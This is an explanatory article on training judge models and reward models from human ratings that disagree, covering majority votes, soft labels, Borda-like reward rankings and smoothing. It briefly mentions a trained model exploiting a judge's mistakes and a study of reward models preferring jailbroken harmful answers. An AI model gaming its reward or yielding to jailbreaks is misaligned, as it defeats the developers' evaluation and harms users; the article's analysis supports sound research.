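# Fine-tuning judge models on subjective tasks where human raters disagree

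## What is a judge model, and why do its human raters disagree?

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that rates a text or picks the better of two in place of human raters. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, regularly need verdicts on what their models write, such as whether a summary is coherent or which of two replies is more helpful. Human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a judge instead. They either prompt a general-purpose model to judge (an un-tuned judge) or first train it on existing verdicts for the task (a fine-tuned judge).

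On subjective tasks, a judge can only be checked against people's opinions because, unlike arithmetic, these tasks have no answer key. People who read the same text often rate it differently, so it is unclear what a judge should learn to reproduce.

Most judging takes one of two forms. In pointwise judging, the model reads one text and scores it on a fixed scale. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had people rate machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including fluency, the quality of the individual sentences. One summary, about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, repeats the word "camera" three times in a row. Three experts gave it an average of 1.7 for fluency. A judge doing the same task receives the article, the summary, a definition of fluency and an instruction to answer with one digit. If it agrees with the experts,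 it answers 1 or 2.

In pairwise judging, the model reads two texts and picks the better one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One reply discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other is 53 words long. The order of the two texts can affect the judge's choice, so Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, run each comparison in both orders and average the results.

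Developers use judge models to evaluate finished models and to supply rewards during training. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a product the company is now retiring, covers both uses. A developer writes a prompt telling one model to grade another's answers, and the grades become either test results or the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and shifts towards those that score well. *POLARIS* (2026), a method for teaching small models to write long stories, uses a large, un-tuned judge at every training step. A judge's mistakes do more harm in training than in testing, since the model being trained can learn to exploit them.

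Computing requirements also affect the choice of form. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, mainly used pointwise scores because comparisons take far more computing in this kind of training. Their algorithm draws eight answers per prompt. Scoring them takes eight verdicts, while comparing every pair takes 28.

### The probabilities behind a verdict

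A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a digit or a fragment of a word. Before each token it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a likelier token. To see a judge's whole verdict, one keeps the logits of the permitted answers and converts them into probabilities that sum to 1. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, write the conversion as

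$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp z_k(x)}{\sum_{j} \exp z_j(x)}$$

where *x* is the item together with the criterion, and *z<sub>k</sub>* is the logit of rating *k*. Suppose the logits for ratings 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 2.5, 3 and 1.5. The probabilities come to about 2%, 7%, 30%, 50% and 11%. A judge set to print its likeliest answer prints "4", and the reader never learns that 3 was a serious contender.

The discarded numbers are useful because they can distinguish texts with the same printed score. The mean of this distribution is 3.6, while another text with a printed 4 might have a mean of 4.2. Wang and colleagues compared the mean with the printed score across four judges and two collections of human preferences, and the mean predicted the humans' favourite more accurately in 92 of 120 cases. Liu and colleagues used the mean as their training reward for much the same reason.

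The spread of the probabilities depends on the prompt as well as the text. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o explain its reasoning before scoring, the standard deviation of its pointwise verdicts fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale normalized to run from 0 to 1. They attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning, which leaves little uncertainty about the score.

When a provider does not reveal the logits, one can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) drew 40 answers per text this way in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. They also caution against reading too much into the resemblance to a panel of people, since randomness in a model's sampling is different from disagreement between human readers. If a judge puts a 30% probability on "3", it does not follow that 30% of people would give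 the text a 3.

### Judging by prompt and judging after fine-tuning

Everything specific to the task has to go into an un-tuned judge's prompt, including the criterion, the meaning of each score and perhaps some worked examples, so improving the judge means editing the prompt. OpenAI advises including samples of great, fair and poor answers, then checking that the judge ranks a few answers in the order that human experts would. *POLARIS* gives another reason to use an un-tuned judge. A scoring model trained in advance can become outdated because the model it is rewarding gradually drifts away from the kind of writing the scorer was trained on.

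Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Each training example pairs a prompt with a target verdict. The model computes its probabilities for the prompt, and a formula called the cross-entropy loss turns the probability of the target into a penalty:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{target} \mid x)$$

In the example above, a target of 4 has a probability of about 0.50 and a loss of 0.70, while a target of 2 has a probability of about 0.07 and a loss of 2.70. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, which raises the probability of the target rating and lowers that of the others. Over thousands of examples, the judge learns patterns that nobody may have written down, such as how harshly these raters treat repetition. Some developers update every weight, while others freeze the original weights and train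 small added matrices, a method called LoRA that uses fewer computing resources.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 14 billion weights on around 164,000 examples, each consisting of a user's request, a candidate answer and a whole-number score from 0 to 9. A single larger model assigned the scores with its sampling randomness switched off, so every item had exactly one score. After fine-tuning, the judges agreed with the larger model considerably better than they had before. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can copy one consistent standard, but a group of people rarely provides one.

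### How much raters disagree

The three experts in *SummEval* had written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. They rated the output of 16 systems on 100 articles. In the first round, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.413. Alpha measures agreement among several raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Fabbri and colleagues then asked the experts to reconsider any score that differed from another expert's by more than two points, and alpha rose to 0.713. Some of that gain surely came from correcting mistakes. But the experts could see one another's scores while they reconsidered, and Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull answers towards the average, so we can't tell from the rise how much of the original disagreement was error. Afterwards, the experts still disagreed most about relevance and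 coherence, arguably the most subjective of the four qualities they rated.

Raters can also agree with one another and still rate badly. Crowd workers who scored the same summaries reached an agreement of 0.492, higher than the experts' first round, but their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. The crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores on every criterion. For the summary with the repeated "camera", they averaged 2.8 on fluency and 3.2 on factual consistency, while the experts gave it 1.7 and a perfect 5. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make the general point in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that raters can agree while all misreading the concept in the same way.

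Raters disagree more visibly about emotion labels. GoEmotions is a collection of 58,011 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five raters who chose among 27 emotions and "neutral". Inoshita and colleagues found that raters agreed fully on only 13.6% of the comments. No two raters shared a label on 6.3%, and raters partly agreed on the remaining 80.0%. Part of this disagreement comes from the number of options, since raters choosing from 28 can easily pick different but similar labels. But raters also disagree when choosing between just two replies. Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred opposite replies in about 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2, after excluding pairs on which everyone was close to indifferent.

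### Where the disagreement comes from

Some disagreement comes from slips and inattention. Tired raters misclick, skim, or go by keywords. Abercrombie and colleagues, in *Consistency is Key* (2025), found that the same person gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Carelessness may not explain all of this, because a conscientious rater can waver over a hard case. Better instructions do little for raters who don't follow the existing ones. Harvey and colleagues recommend retraining them or giving them feedback, and removing them if that fails.

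Slips are also hard to spot from the ratings alone. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four raters explained their labels on 500 items, then checked their own and one another's explanations. What had looked like legitimate differences of opinion often turned out to include errors. Asking the same rater twice helps distinguish errors from real disagreement, since someone with a settled view should give the same answer again. Few papers report doing this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

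Other disagreements arise because the item is ambiguous. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a post containing a reclaimed slur, which may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote it. Requests can be ambiguous too. When asked to "pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program), one model in Zhang and colleagues' data described itself as a server, while another printed a command prompt and waited. Both readings are reasonable. Raters can't learn from a rubric who wrote a post or what a user meant, so the remedy is to add context or drop the item. Instructions can at most set a convention for doubtful cases.

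Better instructions help most when the rubric is vague. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", a rater asked to label names could mark Berlin as a place or as an organization, and one line of guidance settles it. Instructions can have a large effect even on a charged subject. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment in which three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.20 in the group that gave their own opinions, 0.15 in the group that received a short definition, and 0.78 in the group that received detailed guidelines.

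However, the raters with detailed guidelines were applying somebody else's standard, and their own views on hate speech presumably differed as much as before. Such lasting differences in taste, values and background are the remaining cause of disagreement, and they seem to be the main one on preference data. Zhang and colleagues attribute over 75% of the disagreements they examined to things like length, technical depth and underspecified requests. Length played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the replies, which some raters missed or minded less than others, played a part in 14% and 24%. These shares overlap because one disagreement can have several causes, and they are approximate because the researchers who sorted the cases agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6).

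Raters disagree because of their values as well as their tastes. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does, and that community members interpret language about gangs differently from academics. They warn against using demographics as a shortcut for predicting raters' answers. On less socially loaded tasks, such as rating how similar two words are, group membership does not consistently explain raters' answers, and a group's average is a poor guide to any one member's.

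Researchers disagree about whether instructions *should* remove such differences. Harvey and colleagues list clearer instructions among the remedies for subjectivity. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement rooted in beliefs and experience as signal that should be captured and analysed, and calls disagreement noise only when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines. The answer depends largely on the purpose of the ratings. A website operator enforcing a hate-speech policy wants raters to apply that policy, but a developer who wants to know which stories readers enjoy would learn very little from raters trained to give the same answer.

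The cause of a disagreement also limits what a judge can learn from it. No model can predict a misclick from the text. But when raters disagree because some like long replies and others don't, similar people will disagree about similar replies again. Xu and Jurgens therefore separate random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

A judge might therefore have to predict either the consensus verdict (the majority answer or the mean score) or the spread of ratings (the share of raters who would give each answer). Suppose every rater gives one summary a 3, but half give a second summary a 1 and half give it a 5. Both summaries have a mean of 3, and a judge could predict both means perfectly without showing that raters disagree about the second summary.

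## What does a judge learn from one label per item?

Judges usually learn from one label per item, even when several people rated it. Developers commonly get that label by taking the majority vote, averaging the scores and rounding to a whole number, or using one rater's answer. Judges learn quite different things depending on the method, even though the training files all have a text in one column and an answer in the other, and the training code handles them identically.

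The difference follows from the cross-entropy loss, −ln *P*(target). Take a large group of pairs that look much the same to the judge, where a share *a* of the labels favour reply A and the rest favour reply B. If the judge gives A a probability of *q* on all of them, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -a \ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is −*a*/*q* + (1−*a*)/(1−*q*), which is zero only when *q* = *a*. The loss is therefore lowest when the judge's probability equals the share of labels that favour A, and the same holds for scales with more than two answers. So a judge learns how often each answer appears *as a label* on a given kind of item. Whether people would give each answer that often depends on how the developer made the labels.

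### Majority votes

Suppose 60% of all possible raters prefer A and 40% prefer B. A developer who polls a very large panel and records only the majority choice will label this pair and every similar pair A. The fraction of A labels, *a*, is then 1, so the loss keeps falling as the judge's predicted probability of A, *q*, approaches 1. Training pushes the logit for A up without limit unless the developer stops it early or penalizes large weights.

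Real panels are small, and a small panel's majority sometimes differs from the population's. Three raters drawn from this population favour A with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%, so a judge trained on their majority votes would settle near 65%. Larger panels give higher figures:

| Raters per item | Chance that the majority favours A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
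| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

The population's opinion is the same in every row, but a developer who pays for more raters and keeps only the majority vote gets a more overconfident judge.

In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) studied a simple linear classifier that chooses between two answers, assuming that all raters follow one underlying rule with some randomness. They proved that the classifier recovers the right probabilities when it trains on every individual label. When it trains on the majority votes of *m* raters, its logits are too large by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of *m*. The factor is the same for every logit, so the classifier still picks the same answer.

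Cheng and colleagues tested the theory on photographs. One set had 108 pictures of two similar-looking species of blue bird, each labeled by 39 crowd workers. A classifier trained on all the labels matched the workers' probabilities better than one trained on majority votes, and also made fewer errors. On CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each, the two methods barely differed until they kept only the 441 pictures on which at most 90% of raters agreed. Most of the other pictures had unanimous labels, so taking the majority vote discarded nothing.

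Majority votes exaggerate how far raters lean towards one answer, which helps when a question has a right answer. If three raters are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, their majority is right about 97% of the time. A judge that reproduced the dissenting 10% would only reproduce mistakes. Cheng and colleagues give two more technical reasons to use votes. When most items are close to a coin flip for the raters, voting loses little accuracy compared with keeping every label. And when the model of rater behaviour is wrong, for instance because it treats reliable and unreliable raters alike, a classifier trained on votes keeps improving as the panel grows, while one trained on every label stops improving.

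Majority voting makes no distinction between a difference in taste and a rater's mistake. If 60% of people like long replies and a large panel votes on every pair, the long reply wins every time, and the training data contains almost no sign of the other 40%'s preference. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as erasing minority views by construction. It is less unfair when different people dissent on each item, because everyone is then in the majority some of the time, but the judge still never learns which votes were close.

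### Rounded means

Averaging can produce a score that no rater gave. If half the raters give a summary a 1 and half give it a 5, the training target is 3, so the judge learns to predict 3.

Small panels make the result stranger. The mean rating of three raters drawn from this divided population will be 1, 2⅓, 3⅔ or 5, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. After rounding, the labels are 1, 2, 4 and 5, so a judge trained on many such summaries would put 75% of its probability on 2 and 4. With four raters per summary, the most common label would be 3. Anyone who read these probabilities as a forecast of human opinion would expect mild disagreement around the middle of the scale, even though people either loved or hated the summary.

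A developer who only wants the average score can reasonably train on averages, but has little reason to round them. Training on squared error (the squared gap between the judge's score and the raters') leads the judge to predict the unrounded mean, such as 3.4.

### One randomly drawn rater

Using a single rater's answer is the only one of the three practices that trains the judge to match the rating distribution, although it looks the crudest because it ignores the other raters. If the developer draws one rater at random for each item, about 60% of the labels on our group of similar pairs will favour A. Then *a* = 0.6, and the judge's loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 60%. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) trains this way by default, because the loss on one random rater is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over all the raters.

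Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this by looking at a single training step. Each label pushes the logit of the chosen answer up by 1 minus its current probability, and pushes every other logit down by its own probability. The actual step is these amounts times a small constant. For a judge already at 60/40, a label of A pushes A's logit up by 0.4 and a label of B pushes it down by 0.6. Labels of A arrive 60% of the time, so the average push is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, and the judge fluctuates around 60/40 without tending to leave it. With majority labels, every push would raise A's logit. The drawback of random labels is the fluctuation, which is largest on the items that divide raters most.

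A judge trained on one label per item can learn how raters split only by pooling similar items. To learn a 60/40 split, for example, it must make roughly the same prediction for many pairs whose labels differ. A large model may instead memorize each pair's label, especially when training passes over the same data repeatedly. The label for a given pair is the same every time, so training pushes the judge towards certainty, just as a majority vote would. That label may also be one that only a minority of raters would have given.

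Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured the harm from reusing the same drawn label on CIFAR-10H. They trained an image classifier for 200 epochs, drawing a new human label for every picture at the start of each epoch. Its average loss against the full set of human labels was 0.503. When they kept each drawn label for 5, 10 or 50 epochs before drawing again, the loss rose to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669. Majority labels gave 0.728, so keeping labels for 50 epochs lost most of the benefit of drawing them at random. Developers usually fine-tune language models for far fewer epochs, so the effect on a judge may well be smaller. But a developer who collected only one label per item can't draw a new one, and has to train briefly and watch the loss on held-out items.

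Raters also need to be assigned to items at random. If half the raters like long replies and half like short ones, but the first group labels all the programming questions and the second labels all the travel questions, the judge will learn that nearly everyone wants long answers about programming and short ones about travel. Test data collected the same way would have the same bias, so it wouldn't reveal the problem to the developer. Such assignments could easily arise when raters choose their own tasks or specialists handle particular topics.

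With random assignment and enough similar items, a single label per item can suffice. Li and colleagues prove a matching result for judges that state a probability in words and are trained by reinforcement learning on one yes-or-no label per item.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

On the pair that splits raters 60/40, accuracy can't distinguish a judge that gives A a probability of 99%, as majority labels encourage, from one that gives it 60%. Both choose A, so both match the majority label and agree with 60% of individual raters.

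KL divergence, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the true one, separates them easily. For the confident judge it is

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.99} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.01} \approx 1.18$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For the 60/40 judge it is 0. The confident judge's penalty comes entirely from the second term, because it gave a probability of 1% to an answer that 40% of raters chose.

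The Brier score penalizes overconfidence less heavily. It is the squared difference between the probability given to A and the rater's choice, counting A as 1 and B as 0. Averaged over the raters, it is 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.99², or about 0.39, for the confident judge, and 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for the judge that gives A a probability of 0.6. Lower is better, and 0.24 is the lowest average possible here, since even someone who knows the exact split can't tell what the next rater will choose.

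Li and colleagues state that if raters split on some items, a judge that gives all-or-nothing verdicts will score strictly worse than one that reports the true shares, under any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found on three datasets that judges trained on majority labels matched the raters' distribution less closely than judges trained on the full distribution, and were no more accurate.

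How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the probability. The confident judge works just as well if the developer only needs it to pick the better of two replies. But a developer who averages its probabilities over a thousand such pairs would conclude that 99% of people prefer one chatbot to another, when the true figure is 60%. The confident judge is also useless for deciding which items a human should review.

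### One score per reply, and the Borda count

Many fine-tuned judges are reward models, which give each reply a single score that another model then learns to maximize. Developers commonly train them on pairwise labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

For one pair alone, this works much as before, and *Differential Voting* (2026) notes that the loss leads to the majority's choice. It gets more complicated when the same score must also be used to compare a reply with many others.

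Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on labels pooled from different people ranks replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When the loss is lowest, each reply's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average, which is its Borda count. A reply with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the replies in the same order as the Borda counts.

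This can depart from majority opinion, for example when three raters rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst and two others rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Reply A beats both of the other replies head-to-head, but B has the highest fitted score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failings of Borda-like rules. The scores also imply that only 42% of raters prefer A to B, when 60% do. The model gets this split wrong even with every rater's label in the training data, because one number per reply can't represent that some raters rank A first and others rank it last.

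The outcome changes if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues show that the model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by the number of head-to-head contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so the chatbot learns to give A, even though two of the five raters like it least. It isn't obvious which rule is better. The Borda count favours replies that nearly everyone finds acceptable, which critics say tend to be bland. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival last.

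These theorems assume unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely chosen score for every reply. Real reward models are trained on only a few comparisons and have to compute the score from the text, so their scores should tend to follow the Borda count rather than match it exactly.

Neither rule takes account of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and makes everyone else 1 point worse off, including it brings an average gain of 1.2 points per user, yet 80% of the labels will favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons,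 which record what people prefer but not by how much. They also show that pooling doesn't harm the ranking when the differences between raters act like random noise that affects every reply in the same way. Careless mistakes come fairly close to meeting this condition, but the Pell Grant example doesn't meet it because the information matters far more to low-income students than to other users.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real data, a public set of comparisons in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful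 reply to an ordinary question. The model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time and picked the more helpful reply 68% of the time. They blame this kind of pooling for part of chatbots' vulnerability to jailbreaks. Some compromise between the two aims is surely desirable, but the mix of labels determined this one without anyone choosing it.

### How judges behave where raters split

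Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give two replies closer scores when people disagree about which is better. They trained versions of Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, on the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 preference data, some on aggregated labels and some on every rater's label. One version, trained on aggregated labels to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings, scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on the winner. The average gap was 1.34 when raters had strong and opposite preferences and 0.86 when most raters considered the pair a tie, so a small gap was a much better sign of a tie than of strong disagreement.

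Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a small gap between the two scores could identify the divisive pairs. They measured this with AUROC, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. The Bradley–Terry models got between 0.44 and 0.49, whether trained on majority votes or on every label.

Training on every label has the same expected target as training on labels from randomly drawn raters, so the result for every label seems to contradict the derivation for random raters. The likely explanation is that the model gives each reply a single score. If half the raters love A and half love B, a Bradley–Terry model can at best give A and B similar scores, as it also does when no rater has a preference. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each reply reached an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65, and the best of them on MultiPref picked the winner as accurately as the majority-vote model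 (both 66%). An AUROC of 0.65 is still modest, but it suggests that changing the labels may achieve little unless the model can also express disagreement.

Un-tuned judges were just as decisive. Given a standard prompt for comparing chatbot replies, a judge declared a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters agreed and in 76% of those on which they had strong and opposite preferences. The prompt asked which reply was better, not whether people would disagree, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. When raters were divided over a pair in which one reply complied with a request and the other refused, the judge favoured the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues also looked at the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that uses a judge to compare chatbots. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge favoured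 compliance every time. A chatbot designed to refuse such requests would therefore lose points for a policy that many raters support.

Aggregated labels may also be harder to learn from, because they don't follow any one person's rule. Suppose some raters hear anger in a sarcastic compliment and others don't. Each rater is consistent, but the majority label on such posts depends on who is on the panel. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) tests for this effect in six models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini. Each prompt gave the model 45 labelled examples and asked it to label new posts for emotions or moral themes. The examples stayed the same from run to run, but their labels came either from one rater or from the aggregate, and the model had to predict labels from the same source. In 11 of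 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model predicted the aggregate labels less well than it predicted those of most individual raters.

The models did learn from a rater with a clear habit. One person applied the label "authority" whenever a post mentioned an authority figure, and the models' predictions of that label improved in 11 of 12 settings after they saw that person's examples. However, the test sets had only 71 to 100 posts, and the disadvantage of aggregated labels was less clear when the examples included written reasoning. The study also prompted the models without fine-tuning them. A much smaller model trained on the aggregated labels predicted them better than any of the prompted models did, so the inconsistencies in such labels don't make them unlearnable.

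These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. A later experiment suggests that training a model on single right answers, even for other tasks, may make it worse at predicting disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with one correct answer, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The models estimated what share of people would, for example, call a post hateful. On the items that divided raters most, the reasoning models came closer to the true share in only 18% of the matched comparisons. On a random sample of items, they came closer in 62%, probably because people largely agree on most items, so a confident guess is usually about right.

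## How can disagreement be represented as a distribution?

The simplest way to represent disagreement is to count answers. If 100 people compare two replies and 62 prefer reply A, the soft label for that pair is 62% A and 38% B. On a five-point scale, the soft label is a set of five shares that add up to 100%. For an item *x* with *m* raters, Lyu and colleagues define the share who gave answer *k* as

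$$P_H(k \mid x) = \frac{\text{number of raters who gave } x \text{ the answer } k}{m}$$

A judge's probabilities for each answer have the same form as the shares of raters who chose each answer, so a developer can compare the two directly, or train the judge on the shares instead of a single answer.

The soft label describes only the people who rated the item, who are a sample of the population that the rating distribution describes. Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target, rather than a noisy measurement of a hidden right answer. This is persuasive for questions of taste if the target is the population's distribution, but a small panel gives only a noisy measurement of that distribution.

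### How far off a small panel can be

If a share *p* of the population prefers A, the share in a random panel of *m* raters will typically miss *p* by about one standard error:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

When 60% of the population prefers A, the formula gives these errors:

| Raters per item | Standard error | Chance that the panel is unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 points | 28% |
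| 5 | 22 points | 9% |
| 10 | 15 points | 1% |
| 20 | 11 points | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 5 points | under 0.1% |

Halving the error takes four times as many raters. Going from three raters to five only cuts the chance of a wrong majority from 35% to 32%. Unanimity in a panel of three is also weak evidence of consensus, since all three raters agree 28% of the time even on this divisive pair.

Small panels also understate disagreement on average. Two random people disagree about this pair with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 48%. If a developer puts a panel's observed share into the same formula, the result averages (*m* − 1)/*m* of the true figure. For a panel of three, that average is 32%. Multiplying by *m*/(*m* − 1) removes this bias, though any single panel's estimate remains very rough.

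These errors matter less in training, where a judge can learn from many similar items, than when a developer needs to know whether one particular item is divisive.

### What happened with 100 raters

The ChaosNLI dataset shows how much a small panel of raters can miss. It covers natural language inference, in which people read a short context and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The development sets of two standard collections, SNLI and MNLI, had five labels for each item, and researchers treated the majority label as the right answer. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) selected 3,113 items on which only three of the five raters had agreed and collected 100 new labels for each.

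The majority label changed for 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MNLI items. The selected items had close votes, which are the most likely to flip, so these rates don't apply to SNLI and MNLI as a whole. The changed items make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI development set, not counting any changes that relabeling the other items might have produced.

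In one SNLI item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement to judge is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five raters called this definitely correct, but 93 of the new 100 chose "neither". If 93% of people would choose "neither", a panel of five would produce the original vote only about 0.3% of the time. But the full set had about 10,000 items, and selecting those with 3–2 votes picks out this kind of accident. Other items stayed divided. For example, the new raters split 50/50 on whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

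Even 100 raters are not always enough to establish the majority answer. Nie and colleagues asked a separate panel of 100 raters to label 200 items from each collection. The panel's majority answer matched the first panel's on 94% of the SNLI items but only 86% of the MNLI items.

Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't use agreement to check label quality. They mixed in control items on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed, and blocked workers who got under 75% of them right or missed four in a row. The remaining workers averaged about 92% on these items, so a minority of a few percent in a soft label may consist entirely of mistakes.

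Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used ChaosNLI to test how well smaller panels identify divisive items. The test measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the answers are evenly spread. Entropy computed from three raters correlated at only 0.44 with entropy from all 100 raters. The correlation was 0.74 for ten raters and 0.85 for twenty.

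### Smoothing the counts

If three raters all choose A, the soft label is 100% A, and training on it pushes the judge towards certainty. One remedy is to blend each soft label with the average distribution over all the training items. If that average is 50/50 and gets 25% of the weight, a 3–0 vote becomes 87.5% to 12.5%. Lyu and colleagues smooth labels this way for unordered categories. They choose the weight by leave-one-out testing, which hides one rating at a time and checks how well the smoothed distribution of the remaining ratings predicts it.

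A fixed weight has the drawback of treating a panel of 100 with as much suspicion as a panel of three. A Dirichlet prior avoids this by adding imaginary ratings to the real ones. If *c<sub>k</sub>* raters chose answer *k* and the prior adds *α<sub>k</sub>* imaginary ratings, the smoothed share is

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{c_k + \alpha_k}{m + \sum_j \alpha_j}$$

The imaginary ratings matter less as real ones accumulate. A developer can also estimate how many imaginary ratings to add by measuring how much the split varies from item to item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted such distributions to several datasets to simulate raters. For one dataset of social media comments that people had labelled toxic or not, the fitted values were 1.37 and 1.33. Used as a prior, these values would turn a 3–0 vote into about 76% to 24%, and a 100–0 vote into about 99% to 1%.

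For D3code, a dataset of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries, the fitted values were 6.08 and 2.88. With this prior, three raters all choosing the rarer answer would raise its estimated share to only 49%. The prior is stronger because D3code's items differ less in how people rate them, so an unusual vote is more likely to reflect who happened to be on the panel.

A little smoothing can help, but too much is harmful. Kohli trained a small language model on ChaosNLI labels from ten raters and measured its KL divergence from the 100-rater distribution on new items. Adding a third of an imaginary rating to each of the three answers lowered the divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, almost the 0.136 from training on all 100 raters. But with panels of three, adding one full imaginary rating per answer meant that half of every soft label was imaginary, and the divergence rose from 0.160 to 0.209.

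Label smoothing needs only the majority label. It moves a fixed share of the probability from that label to all the answers equally, so the targets contain no information about which items raters disagree on. In Kohli's main comparison, the best version reduced the divergence from 0.226 to 0.175, while real soft labels reduced it to 0.136. Label smoothing didn't help the model recognize divisive items. The correlation between the model's entropy and the raters' entropy stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every smoothing strength, about the same as with plain majority labels, compared with 0.64 for soft labels.

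Some developers produce soft labels with softmax, the function that turns a judge's logits into probabilities. *Embracing Diversity* (Muscato, Bushipaka et al., 2025) applies it to labels from three raters. Applying softmax to raw counts is risky with larger panels. With four possible answers, a 2–1 vote becomes 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%, which resembles ordinary smoothing. But a 60–40 vote among 100 raters becomes almost exactly 100% to 0%, because softmax depends on the difference between the counts, not their ratio.

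### Dawid–Skene and the sincere minority

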